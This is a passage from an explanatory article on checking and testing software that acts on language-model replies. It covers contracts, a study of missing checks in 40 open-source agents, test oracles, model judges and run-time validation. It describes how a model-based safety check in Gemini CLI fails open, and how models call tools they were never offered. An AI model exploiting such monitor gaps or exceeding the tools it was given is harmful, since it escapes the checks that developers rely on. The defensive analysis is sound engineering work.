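- which sources support which claims
- which events make earlier evidence out of date
- who must give permission, and what the rules allow

Alglave and Cousot state that the framework doesn't construct or verify these inputs and can't recover the meaning of a message from ordinary prose. The passport example depends on a single entry recording that the edit invalidates the form check. When the researchers deleted that entry, the judgments that relied on it failed. If a developer forgot the entry, the guard would follow its rules correctly and still accept the old form check as current, so the requirement gap would remain, but in a list of events rather than in a prompt.

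The practical tests were small. In a set of eight prepared cases, the full check accepted all three valid actions and rejected all five invalid ones, while a check of the data type alone rejected none of the invalid ones. In a separate test, the program exported a passport form that Oma had confirmed and blocked the export of one edited after confirmation. None of the tests used a live model, so they show that the checks can work as designed, but not how many errors they would prevent in a real application.

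### What carries over, and what does not

Nondeterminism is the easiest part of a model call to fit into existing theory. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) compare sampling to a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. The scheduler's choices are hard to predict, but programmers write reliable software on top of it because they know its limits. A schema and a check put similar limits on a model's reply.

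Contracts carry over too, although an action's precondition often has to mention earlier events. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent tries to refund $127 for order 4821. The request has the right form, but the shop's policy requires the customer to have returned the item, and the last tool reply listed the order as "not shipped". A monitor checks the precondition against the record of events so far and blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

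Compositional reasoning still applies in full to the properties that the program itself enforces. The proof about the invoice program doesn't depend on which model reads the invoice, so it stays valid if the provider replaces the model. Measured probabilities don't automatically carry over to a new model. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of steps that they tested. After a model update, the developer still knows that the program can't pay more than the order value, but has to measure again how often it pays the right amount.

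Barke and Murali identify three assumptions that no longer hold cleanly for agents. Classical analysis starts from a fixed program, but an agent may rewrite its own instructions, memory or code while it runs. Classical analysis also assumes that basic conditions have definite answers, whereas a cooking agent may need a fallible model to decide whether food is rotten. Third, people may disagree about what happened in a run. Suppose a rule forbids taking a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent passes a resource it holds to a sub-agent. The agents obeyed the rule if the log records the release before the sub-agent starts, but broke it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes.

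The biggest loss is the ability to work out a program's behaviour by reading its code. Someone who reads the invoice program can determine exactly what it will do if the model returns £900, £1,200 or nothing, but they have to run the model to find out which of these they will get for a particular invoice.

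## How well do real programs check the model replies they act on?

The proof about the invoice program depends on one line, which compares the amount with the order value before the program pays. If the developer had forgotten that line, or written it so that it missed some amounts, the proof would fail. In October 2026, Weng and colleagues published a study of how often real programs contain the checks they need. It covers 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which write software, and STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles.

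At 82% of the call sites, the program checks something in code both before and after the call. But only 5.3% of call sites meet their whole expected contract, meaning everything the study concluded the call needs. The 5.3% figure depends heavily on how the researchers decided what a call needs.

### How to find a missing check

Reading a program's code shows only the checks it contains. People who read the code first also tend to overlook the checks it omits, just as specifications that models write from code can repeat its bugs. The researchers therefore needed a list of necessary checks that did not come from the code.

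They began by finding the call sites. Automated analysis identified 1,226 candidates, and an AI agent worked out which of them were real model calls. Other agents split the replies into 917 separate outputs, since one reply may contain both a choice of tool and a message for the user, and traced what the program does with each. Four more agents then reconstructed and compared the contracts. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of these four worked in its own context:

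1. The first agent reads the code around the call and describes what the call must achieve. Every statement has to remain true if a developer replaces the prompt format, the schema, the parser and the fallback.
2. The second agent sees only this description. It lists ways the call could fail and proposes constraints to prevent them. It keeps a constraint only if it can give an example of a failure that would otherwise happen, if the constraint rejects no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints don't already imply it. The result is the expected contract.
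3. The third agent sees only the code and lists every constraint that the program imposes. This is the implemented contract.
4. The fourth agent compares the two contracts and decides whether the program satisfies each expected constraint.

Suppose a program calls a model to choose the next tool. The first agent might write that the model must choose an available tool that advances the user's task. The second might derive from this the constraint that the chosen tool is one the program offered. If the third finds that the program checks only whether the reply parses, the fourth records the constraint as missing.

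Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, checking every item in most steps and a sample in the two largest. Two of them judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. The reviewers who judged the expected contracts could not see the code either.

### What the programs do with the replies

Nearly half of the outputs (48%) reach control flow, where they can affect which operations the program performs, or an interpreter that runs them as code. They don't necessarily change a decision on every run. About 40% of these outputs are free text, which is usually harder to check than a choice from a fixed list.

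Before writing an article, STORM asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it would treat a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. A survey that counted checks would include this one despite these gaps.

### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues also recorded whether each constraint that a program imposes is prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound. One of the 40 systems, the financial agent TradingAgents, has examples of all three levels:

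| Level | Example in TradingAgents |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt asks for at most eight market indicators |
| Code-checked | The program checks that the reply contains a tool call |
| Capability-bound | The program gives an analyst only four tools |

Across all the systems, the programs enforce 78% of their constraints in code or by withholding a capability. However, 67% of the constraints on the request are stated in the prompt and not enforced by the program. Code can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But it can always check the 268 prompt-only constraints, found in 27 systems, that concern only the form of the reply, such as the length of a list or the exact names it may contain.

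Code checks 97% of the constraints that apply after the model call, but there is hardly any other way to enforce a rule on a reply that has already arrived. Most of this code helps the program keep running, and relatively little of it decides whether the reply is acceptable. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range.

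### At most eight indicators

TradingAgents would need only a short check to verify both the number of indicators and their names:

```
def indicators_ok(chosen, allowed):
    return len(chosen) <= 8 and all(name in allowed for name in chosen)
```

This check rejects a reply that has eleven indicators or a misspelled name. Without the check, eleven indicators would probably do little harm beyond making the report longer, but a misspelled name might cause an error later, far from the call that produced it.

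The developer also has to decide what the program does when a reply fails the check. Keeping only the first eight names would satisfy the limit but might discard the most useful indicator. Passing the check also doesn't mean the eight indicators are a good choice. Eight that measured nearly the same thing would pass, even if the developer wanted them to complement each other.

### A tool outside the offered list

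JARVIS, the assistant whose model named tools when it had none to choose from, has a similar problem, but in this case the model's reply determines what the program does. Goose, another general-purpose agent, also accepts names of tools it did not offer the model.

*ToolRLA* (2026) describes a common safeguard. Before running a tool, the program looks up the tool's name in a registry. If the name is unknown, it returns an error that lists the valid tools so the model can correct itself. The researchers also listed the tools in every request and trained the model on examples of recovering from the error. Invented tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the figures don't show how much each measure contributed.

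This safeguard would not have helped JARVIS if the registry was its full catalogue, because the invented identifiers happened to match real tools there. The program has to compare the name with the tools it offered in that particular request:

```
if tool_name not in offered_tools:
    reject(tool_name)
```

When the pool is empty, this code correctly rejects every name.

Recent models still make mistakes of this kind, especially when a program changes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, with reasoning turned off. In the standard set-up, the models chose an unavailable or wrong tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of cases. This rose to 19.6% to 31.4% when the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. Models sometimes call the tools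 they usually use instead of those listed in the request. Checking replies against the list would catch the unavailable tools counted in these figures, but not the listed tools that were wrong for the task.

Besides names, code can check for tool calls that don't fit the environment, such as a command to open a missing file. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, found at least one such call in about a third of the successful coding-agent runs they examined and almost half of the failed ones. Their checker inspects each call before it runs, typically in under two milliseconds. About 94% of its warnings were right, although it missed more than a quarter of the bad calls.

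### How much of the expected contract do programs satisfy?

The comparison covered 2,699 expected constraints, and the programs left 63% of them at least partly unmet:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The program enforces the constraint fully | 37% |
| Partial | It covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | Nothing in the program corresponds to it | 15% |
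| Conflicting | The program allows what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced | The program enforces it too late or too weakly | 4% |

Postconditions were unmet most often, at 72%, compared with 62% for preconditions and 47% for constraints on the request. The programs often check that a reply has the right form, but much less often check that its content is acceptable.

The 5.3% figure looks worse than the table because a single partly enforced constraint disqualifies a call site. The median call site satisfied a third of its expected contract, which is a fairer summary but still a poor result. These results are consistent with 82% of call sites having checks on both sides of the call, since one check before and one after are enough to count.

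Programs did only slightly better at call sites where a reply can affect a decision, leaving 61% of expected constraints unmet there, compared with 66% elsewhere. They also relied slightly less on withholding capabilities at those sites, where it made up 6.7% of constraints, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. When the expected contract called for withholding a capability, the programs did so only a quarter of the time. More often, they used a code check instead.

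### Ten ways to leave a gap

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 unmet constraints by cause. Ten patterns explain 99% of them, and they fall into four groups:

| Where the gap arises | Patterns, with the number of gaps |
|---|---|
| Before the call | The program doesn't check the input (330) or gives the model more authority than it needs (90) |
| In the request | The prompt leaves part of the task unstated (242), or the program damages the input or doesn't mark where it begins and ends (93) |
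| After the call | The program checks only part of the format (249), accepts the content unchecked (253), treats an invalid reply as a normal result (146), runs an action without checking that it is permitted (138), or relies on the prompt for a rule that needs a code check (43) |
| Across paths | The program has the right check, but only on its main path (101) |

Almost half of the gaps arise after the call to the model. STORM, for instance, can write an empty section into an article because its format check is incomplete. JARVIS treats any reply without a "yes" as meaning that it needs no tool, so it handles a reply it can't parse the same way as a "no". SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, enforces its limit of one action per reply in only one of the formats it supports.

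Only 43 of the gaps in the study come from relying on the prompt to enforce a rule that code should check. Moving these rules into code is easy and worthwhile, but it would close few of the gaps. More come from checks that cover too little, which are harder to spot because the code already has a check.

### Do the gaps matter?

The researchers next looked for gaps that could cause a security problem. They set aside 1,407 of the 1,697, for these reasons:

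| Reason | Gaps |
|---|---|
| The gap arose before the model replied | 716 |
| Another check or limit would stop the bad value | 303 |
| Nothing used the value, or no security-relevant code did | 137 |
| The only effect would be a crash or lower quality | 132 |
| The code was unused or needed non-default settings | 84 |
| Other reasons | 35 |

That left 290 gaps. For 114 of them, about 7% of the original total, enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the route to harm. Weng and colleagues traced these 114 gaps to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of those faults in tests. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraints stopped the original failure in all 38 cases but fully fixed only 23 of the faults.

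The 63% figure probably somewhat overstates how exposed the programs are, because another check covers 303 of the gaps. Excluding those would lower the figure to about 52%, and also excluding the 84 gaps in unused or non-default code would bring it just below half.

The security screening removes too much, though, for a developer who cares whether the program does what they wanted. An empty section in an article poses no security risk, but it is a failure for the person who asked for the article. A prompt that leaves out part of the task can easily lead to a wrong answer, yet the screening normally excluded such gaps because they arise before the reply. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how many gaps matter, and the study did not measure how often the other gaps lead to bad results. The findings give a developer good reason to look for missing checks, but they can't be converted into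 an error rate.

### Would other people write the same contracts?

The expected contract is a reconstruction, not something a developer wrote, and an agent inferred each call's purpose from the program. A developer might have had a good reason to omit a constraint, or might have wanted something that doesn't appear in the code or its documentation. A call site that satisfies the whole contract can still return the wrong answer.

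A description written from the code could also carry the code's omissions into the expected contract. The reviewers judged 48 descriptions to be too close to the implementation, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code, so the second agent was not just copying the code. These results are fairly good evidence that the expected contracts did not simply repeat the code's omissions, but they do not rule out that the agent demanded more than the developer needs.

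The agents all used the same model, so they could all misread what a call is for in the same way. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), which catalogues the risks of using language models in software research, warns that extraction errors can spread into later stages of analysis. Here, an error in the first agent's description would affect the expected contract and then the verdict. Human review should catch many such errors, but the reviewers judged and corrected contracts that agents had proposed, and it is easier for reviewers to agree on those than on contracts they write from scratch.

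The reviewers' agreement also looks less impressive on a second measure. For whether the descriptions were independent of the implementation, the paper reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, is only 0.33. Both measures correct for agreement by chance, but they estimate chance differently. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 descriptions. Both approve 92, both reject 2, and they disagree about 6, with each rejecting 3 that the other approves. They agree 94% of the time, and each approves 95% of the descriptions.

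- Kappa puts chance agreement at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.
- AC1 puts it at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93.

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet attributes this paradox to the poor way kappa calculates chance agreement. Weng and colleagues reasonably preferred AC1 because most of their items were correct. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the two measures are not comparable, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. In the example, eight descriptions were rejected by at least one reviewer, and the reviewers agreed on only two of those. The study's figures similarly show that the reviewers approved most of the same items, but not that they could reliably identify the same flawed ones. Agreement on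 the expected constraints themselves was higher, with an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.60.

A second team would probably get a somewhat different figure from 63%, but it would have to disagree about a great many constraints to conclude that most call sites are well protected.

### Programs outside the study

The 40 systems are all open-source agents with more than 5,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers publish code. The researchers excluded plain chatbots, simple question-answering systems and demos. Companies' private programs may check replies better or worse than these agents do. A simple component like the help-desk classifier may need fewer constraints than an agent that chooses its own actions, and a schema that permits only three labels already enforces one of the most important ones.

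The call sites are also unevenly distributed. Two research projects, JARVIS with 57 and STORM with 40, supply almost a fifth of the sample, while Codex and Cline, two widely used coding agents, have two each. The 5.3% figure therefore reflects programs with many separate model calls more than it reflects the most popular agents. This imbalance has less effect on the share of unmet constraints, which was at least 33% in every system, with a median of 64% across systems.

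Studies of broader samples have used cruder methods and found related problems. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues reported that 43.6% of the 692 open-source projects they examined had at least one place where the program requested free text although later code needed structured data. Their tool examines one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when another file contains the check. In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that 26 of 100 applications mishandled the format of a model's output, and that 77 had more than three types of integration defect. Shao and colleagues counted defects, whereas Weng and colleagues also counted missing protection that might never cause a failure, so comparing their percentages can't show whether developers have become more careful since 2024.

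## How can an AI component be tested without a known right answer?

A developer can find a missing check by reading the code around a model call, but they have to run the help-desk model on real emails and judge the results to learn how often it chooses the wrong label. This is an example of the oracle problem, because nobody has a formula for the right label.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, credits William Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. They write that when no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is a person, who may know of expectations that nobody has written down. Checking every result by hand is slow and expensive, so testers look for partial oracles, which can judge only some results or detect only some errors.

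Elaine Weyuker observed in the early 1980s that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one, which explains why partial oracles are useful. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. This must be wrong, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A result of 0.5 would also be wrong, but it would pass the same check.

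For the help-desk program, the main options are:

| Oracle | Example | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The reply must be one of the three labels | "Billing" for a broken login |
| Labelled sample | Staff have sorted 300 old emails | Errors on kinds of email that the sample lacks |
| Metamorphic relation | Adding "Thanks in advance" should not change the label | The same wrong label both times |
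| Model judge | A second model decides whether the label fits | Errors that both models make |

A contract is the easiest of these to apply, because code can check it on thousands of unlabelled emails. The checks that Weng and colleagues found missing from real programs would also work as test oracles. But a test that checks only the contract can't detect a wrong output that satisfies it.

### What 300 successful tests establish

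Suppose a developer picks 300 of last month's emails at random, staff label them, and the model gets all 300 right. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is about 4.9%, so a model that bad would be unlikely to do so well. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance would be exactly 5%:

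1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A convenient approximation for n tests without a failure is 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many tests:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If each email takes a minute to label, the last row requires about 500 hours of labelling. The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails on 0.5% of emails passes 300 tests in a row only 22% of the time. A developer can allow for some failures by running more tests. The 1% bound still holds with one failure in 473 tests, or two in 628. But the developer must choose the number of tests in advance, because adding tests until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

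The bound applies only to emails like those in the sample. If 1% of emails are in German, a sample of 300 contains three on average, and about one sample in 20 contains none. To bound the failure rate on German emails, the developer has to test them separately, and 30 tests without a failure would only lower the upper bound to about 9.5%. German emails could also become more common after the company starts selling in Austria. If the model fails more often on them, the overall failure rate would then rise without any change to the model.

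The tests must also be independent. Three hundred emails from ten customers, or ten rewordings each of 30 emails, provide less evidence than 300 emails from different customers. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the model gets all 300 right, the sample no longer supports the bound, because the prompt may now suit those particular emails. The developer then needs a fresh sample for the final test.

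### Predicting how an answer should change

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a certain way. The tester can check it without knowing the right output for either input. On the invoice with a £1,200 total and a £300 deposit, for example, raising the deposit by £50 should lower the amount due by £50. A reader that ignores deposits fails this test because it returns £1,200 both times, instead of £900 and then £850. But the test misses a reader that always returns £10 too much, because its two results still differ by £50.

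Many relations for text require the output to stay the same, for instance after someone rewords the input. A model that labelled every email "billing" would pass all of these tests. The developer therefore also needs relations that require the output to change, for instance when "I can't log in" replaces "I was charged twice".

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study by its author's group, which the group calls the most exhaustive of this method for language models. The researchers reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and the failure rate reached 80% for some relations.

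Many of these failures were false alarms, so the figures are not error rates for the models. If a program rewords "I can't get into my account to pay" as "I can't pay from my account", it has changed the problem, so a different label may be right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a high rate of false alarms, which it attributes largely to the ambiguity of language. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the similarity score that the tests used to compare answers.

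Rerunning a failed test does little to separate real errors from false alarms. The 2025 paper reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Most (62%) failed in at least six of the ten runs, so randomness in the models was not the main cause. But real errors and false alarms were about equally likely to recur in all ten runs, at 21% and 23%. A false alarm can recur because a test that changes the meaning of an email does so on every run.

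A real failure also doesn't tell the developer which of the two outputs is wrong.

### NOMOS: writing the relations as contracts

The postcondition of an ordinary contract, such as "a person with no income should be denied a loan", describes one run of a program. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) extends contracts to properties that compare k runs. For example, "if a person is denied a loan and their income falls, they should still be denied it" is a 2-safety property because checking it takes two runs.

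Their specification language, NOMOS, has a precondition, ordinary Python code that calls the model, and a postcondition. One example concerns a model that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In simplified form:

```
input x1
x2 := x1 with 1 to 10 more felonies
requires felonies(x2) <= 20
d1 = predict(x1)
d2 = predict(x2)
ensures d1 <= d2      # 0 = low risk, 1 = medium, 2 = high
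```

NOMOS turns this into a test program. The program picks a random person from a dataset, creates the second version, calls the model on both and checks the last line. It records a bug if the model predicts a lower risk for the version with more felonies.

A test can compare more runs when chance affects the results. In a game where a model lands a spacecraft, starting further from the ground should make landing easier, but an unlucky game could still end in a crash. The test therefore plays ten games from each of two starting positions, with the same sequence of random events for both, and passes only if the higher one leads to at least as many successful landings. This requirement is called a 20-safety property because it compares 20 games.

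Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models trained on six datasets, including credit applications, hotel reviews and handwritten digits. They ran 5,000 tests per property and found violations of 24 of them. A digit classifier with 97% accuracy sometimes recognised a blurred image but not the sharp original. A model can be highly accurate on a labelled sample and still violate a property on other inputs, while a less accurate model may satisfy it.

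Passing a test can also mean very little, because a model can satisfy a property by ignoring the information it involves. For example, a model that ignored income would satisfy the loan property. Of the six properties with no violations, four involved information that almost never affected the models' predictions.

The properties can also be wrong. One property for hotel reviews requires that adding another guest's complaints not make the predicted sentiment more positive. If that guest wrote "Nothing, we loved it" under complaints, a more positive prediction might be reasonable. NOMOS would report a bug, and a person would have to notice that the property was wrong.

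These tests need many model calls, and providers may charge for each one. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LaZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips calls when they can't affect the result. Suppose the spacecraft has landed six times from the harder position and twice from the easier one, with three games left from the easier one. It can land at most five times from there, so the property has already failed and LaZ skips the remaining games. LaZ found as many bugs as NOMOS and was typically 33% faster. TestifAI, a tool by Arif and Hartung (2026), tests a model with one or two changes to the input and predicts the results for three or four. This cut calls by 60–80%, and the tool's robustness estimates had an average error below 7%.

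### Keeper: finding inputs for a known answer

Another way around the oracle problem is to start with the answer. A developer who creates a test invoice with a £1,200 total and a £300 deposit knows in advance that the amount due is £900. Keeper, the testing tool for programs that call machine-learning services, does something similar with photos, text and speech. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs*, use the fire alarm Phoenix as an example. It sounds an alarm if one of the top three labels for a photo contains the word "fire". Keeper tests it as follows:

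1. Like ChameleonAPI, it works out which model outputs would reach each branch of the program. For Phoenix, it finds that the alarm needs the label "fire".
2. It finds inputs that should produce this output, using what the researchers call a pseudo-inverse of the service. For an image classifier, the pseudo-inverse is an image search, so Keeper searches Bing for "fire" and downloads the top results.
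3. It runs the program on these photos and records how many reach the alarm.
4. If fewer than 75% do, it reports an accuracy failure. Phoenix sounded the alarm for only 41% of the photos.
5. It looks for a change to the code that would help. For Phoenix, it suggested also accepting the labels "flame" and "ash", which raised the share to 85% without any false alarms in the tests.

The threshold is below 100% because both the model and the search engine make mistakes. Other services need different pseudo-inverses. Keeper prints words on an image to test a service that reads text, and uses a speech synthesiser to test one that transcribes speech. It can't produce a text with an exact sentiment score, so to test sentiment services it uses tweets that people have already labelled as positive, negative or neutral.

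Wan and colleagues avoided Google's own search engine when testing programs that use Google's models, so that the oracle and the model would be less likely to share mistakes. Keeper can therefore find errors that a contract would miss, including mistakes in the surrounding code. One program, Verlan, was supposed to detect animals but contained this condition:

```
if obj.name == "dog" or "animal":
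```

In Python, a non-empty piece of text counts as true, so Verlan treated every photo with a recognised object as a photo of an animal.

A larger evaluation followed in 2024:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 63 | 104 |
| Average share of branches covered | 91% | 95% |
| Accuracy failures | 24 | 51 |
| Branches that could never run, or always ran | 3 | 10 |
| Crashes and similar failures | 8 | 13 |
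| Total failures | 35 | 74 |
| False alarms, not counted above | 2 | 3 |

Random real photos, text and recordings reached fewer branches, and randomly generated data reached fewer still. These methods found some of the crashes but none of the accuracy failures, because they could not determine whether a program should have sounded an alarm.

The coverage figures measure only how much of the code the tests ran. The number of accuracy failures depends on the threshold. In the later evaluation, described by Wan, Liu and colleagues in *Keeper*, raising the threshold to 95% would have added 12 reports, and lowering it to 60% would have removed five. An image search can return unsuitable photos, such as indoor scenes for a program meant for outdoor use. Most of the programs in the 2022 evaluation were demos or research and hackathon projects, so mature software may have fewer of these bugs.

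People did not always agree with Keeper either. In 2022, the researchers showed 100 people the results of four programs before and after its suggested changes. Most preferred the changed versions, but 20–26% preferred the original, depending on the program. In such cases, there may be no single right answer.

The same approach could work for the help-desk program if the developer found emails that should produce each label. A language model could write them, as Keeper used the older model GPT-2 to generate some of its test sentences. But if the same model writes and labels the emails, it may write typical ones that are easy for it to label. Old emails from the billing team's inbox would be a better source, as long as people, not the model, had sorted them.

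### Asking a second model

Developers increasingly use a second model to judge the first one's output. A model judge can assess free text that simple rules can't check, and it costs much less than human review. Its usefulness depends on how often its verdicts about what is correct match people's, and on which mistakes it misses.

Judges do well when they have an answer key. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, had people check 300 answers that its judge had marked. The judge had access to reference answers and agreed with the human verdict on 92.7% of them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that came with official answers, and agreed with people on 88.3%:

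| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge passed about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but it failed 15% of those they considered right. It sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. A developer relying on the judge would have estimated the model's accuracy at 62%, whereas people rated it at 72%.

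An answer key removes most of the oracle problem, though, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Judges can do much worse without one. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw the documents the chatbot had retrieved and three examples of how to score answers. Its agreement with people about correctness had a kappa of only 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It also gave higher scores, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with the human raters' 1.24. Agreement was higher on whether answers were grounded in the documents, with a kappa of 0.40. A judge may therefore be more useful for checking whether a reply follows from a given text than for deciding whether it is right.

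Agreement also depends on which people do the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not rating at random. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. For the help-desk program, the raters should probably be the staff who handle the emails.

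Combining several people's ratings into one label can hide their disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining ratings this way often makes AI judges appear to match or beat people on software-engineering tasks. If three staff members disagree about an email, a judge doesn't become a better authority than any of them by agreeing with the majority label.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

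A judge that misses errors also weakens the statistical bound on the failure rate. Suppose it finds no failures in 300 replies. The upper bound is about 1% if the judge catches every wrong reply, about 2% if it catches half, and about 10% if it catches a tenth. These figures assume that the developer knows what share of errors the judge catches, which they can estimate only with human labels.

Because models often share mistakes, a model used as a judge is likely to miss errors it would have made itself. If the component and the judge both take "I paid for a year yesterday and now I can't log in" to be about billing, the judge will confidently approve the wrong label. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that judges favour text they have written, and that a judge can be highly consistent without agreeing with people.

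Adding more judges may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, and they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Using more capable versions did not remove the overlap. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreements among the human raters or unwritten rules the raters followed, and the researchers couldn't separate these causes. Still, agreement among three such judges is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

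A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, as well as those it failed. Checking only the failures would find replies the judge wrongly failed but miss any it wrongly passed.

### When the model changes but the API does not

All of this evidence concerns the model that the developer tested. A provider can replace that model while the program keeps sending the same requests and receiving replies in the same format, so the developer can't detect the change from the program's code or schema.

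In 2022, one of the crashes that Keeper had found disappeared when Wan and colleagues used a newer version of Google's service. Updates can also make output worse without causing an error, as when an update to GPT-4o made its output harder to skim. Requesting a specific model version, where the provider offers this, prevents such changes until the provider retires that version.

When the model changes, the 1% bound from 300 successful tests no longer applies. The developer has to run the tests again but doesn't need to label everything from scratch, because the old model's replies can serve as a partial oracle. If the developer runs both versions on 1,000 saved emails and 12 get a different label, a person can check just those 12 to see which version was right. Some labels may differ only because of randomness, so it helps to run the old version twice and count how many labels change between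 those two runs.

This comparison misses every error that the two versions share. It also needs careful interpretation when the versions rarely differ. If the new model is worse on nine of the 12 emails and better on three, the result may be due to chance, because a split at least that bad would occur about 7% of the time if each difference were equally likely to go either way. Emails from before the change may not represent those that arrive after it, so the developer should add recent ones to the test.

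A model judge can change in the same way. If the provider updates it, the help-desk program's score may rise or fall even though the program and its own model haven't changed. A developer who keeps a set of replies that people have already labelled can recheck the judge against them before trusting the new score.

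## What do checks and retries achieve while the program runs?

Testing the help-desk model on saved emails shows roughly how often it will be wrong, but not which new emails it will mislabel. Checking each reply as it arrives can stop a bad one from causing harm, and a retry can produce a correct one.

### From reply to action

For restaurant orders, Li recommends checking each reply against the business's own rules before acting on it. A program could do this in four steps:

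1. It parses the reply. A reply that stops halfway fails here.
2. It compares the reply with the schema, including rules that the provider doesn't enforce, such as a limit of 20 on quantities.
3. It tests the content against data it can trust. For example, it looks up every item and extra on the menu and compares the ingredients with the customer's allergies.
4. It accepts the order, asks the model again, asks the customer, or stops.

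The trusted data in step 3, like the order value in the invoice program, must not come from the model. If it did, and the model's reply left out a peanut allergy, the satay noodles would pass the check.

The right response in step 4 depends on the failure. A retry makes sense for a reply that was cut off. If the customer wants pineapple on a burger and the menu doesn't offer it, a retry won't help, so the program should ask what they want instead. For fields that affect safety, Li recommends asking the customer rather than relying on automatic repair.

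*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of check: validators approve or reject a plan before anyone uses it, filters change an action as the system carries it out, and run-time monitors hand control to a fallback when a violation is near. In its example of a validator, GPT-4 proposes plans for a robot to solve a puzzle by rearranging blocks. The validator approves only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never executes an invalid one, but few business tasks have a validator this complete.

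### Why a failed check should stop the action

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues found that it allows the call if the reply is empty, if the reply does not parse, or if the request fails. In simplified form:

```
try:
    verdict = parse(ask_model(tool_call))
except Exception:
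    return ALLOW        # should be DENY
```

Five of the function's six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would block it if the policy check reported an error, but they never do because the code above turns every error into an ordinary approval. Weng and colleagues found similar handling of invalid replies at 128 call sites, in 30 of the 40 systems they studied.

A default like this is dangerous because later code can't distinguish it from a real answer. A default is reasonable if it would be acceptable whatever the model might have replied. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a word-guessing game for Android phones in which a small model writes hints. If the model fails, the game uses simple hints from ordinary code, so the worst result is a dull hint.

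A program can also choose its default carefully. The system in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) uses models to plan how to restore power after an outage. If a model's choice is invalid, code scores each candidate plan and picks the best. Plans gain points for restoring power, especially to critical users, and lose points for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines. Because these violations only lower the score, the chosen plan could still contain one unless the candidate list excludes such plans.

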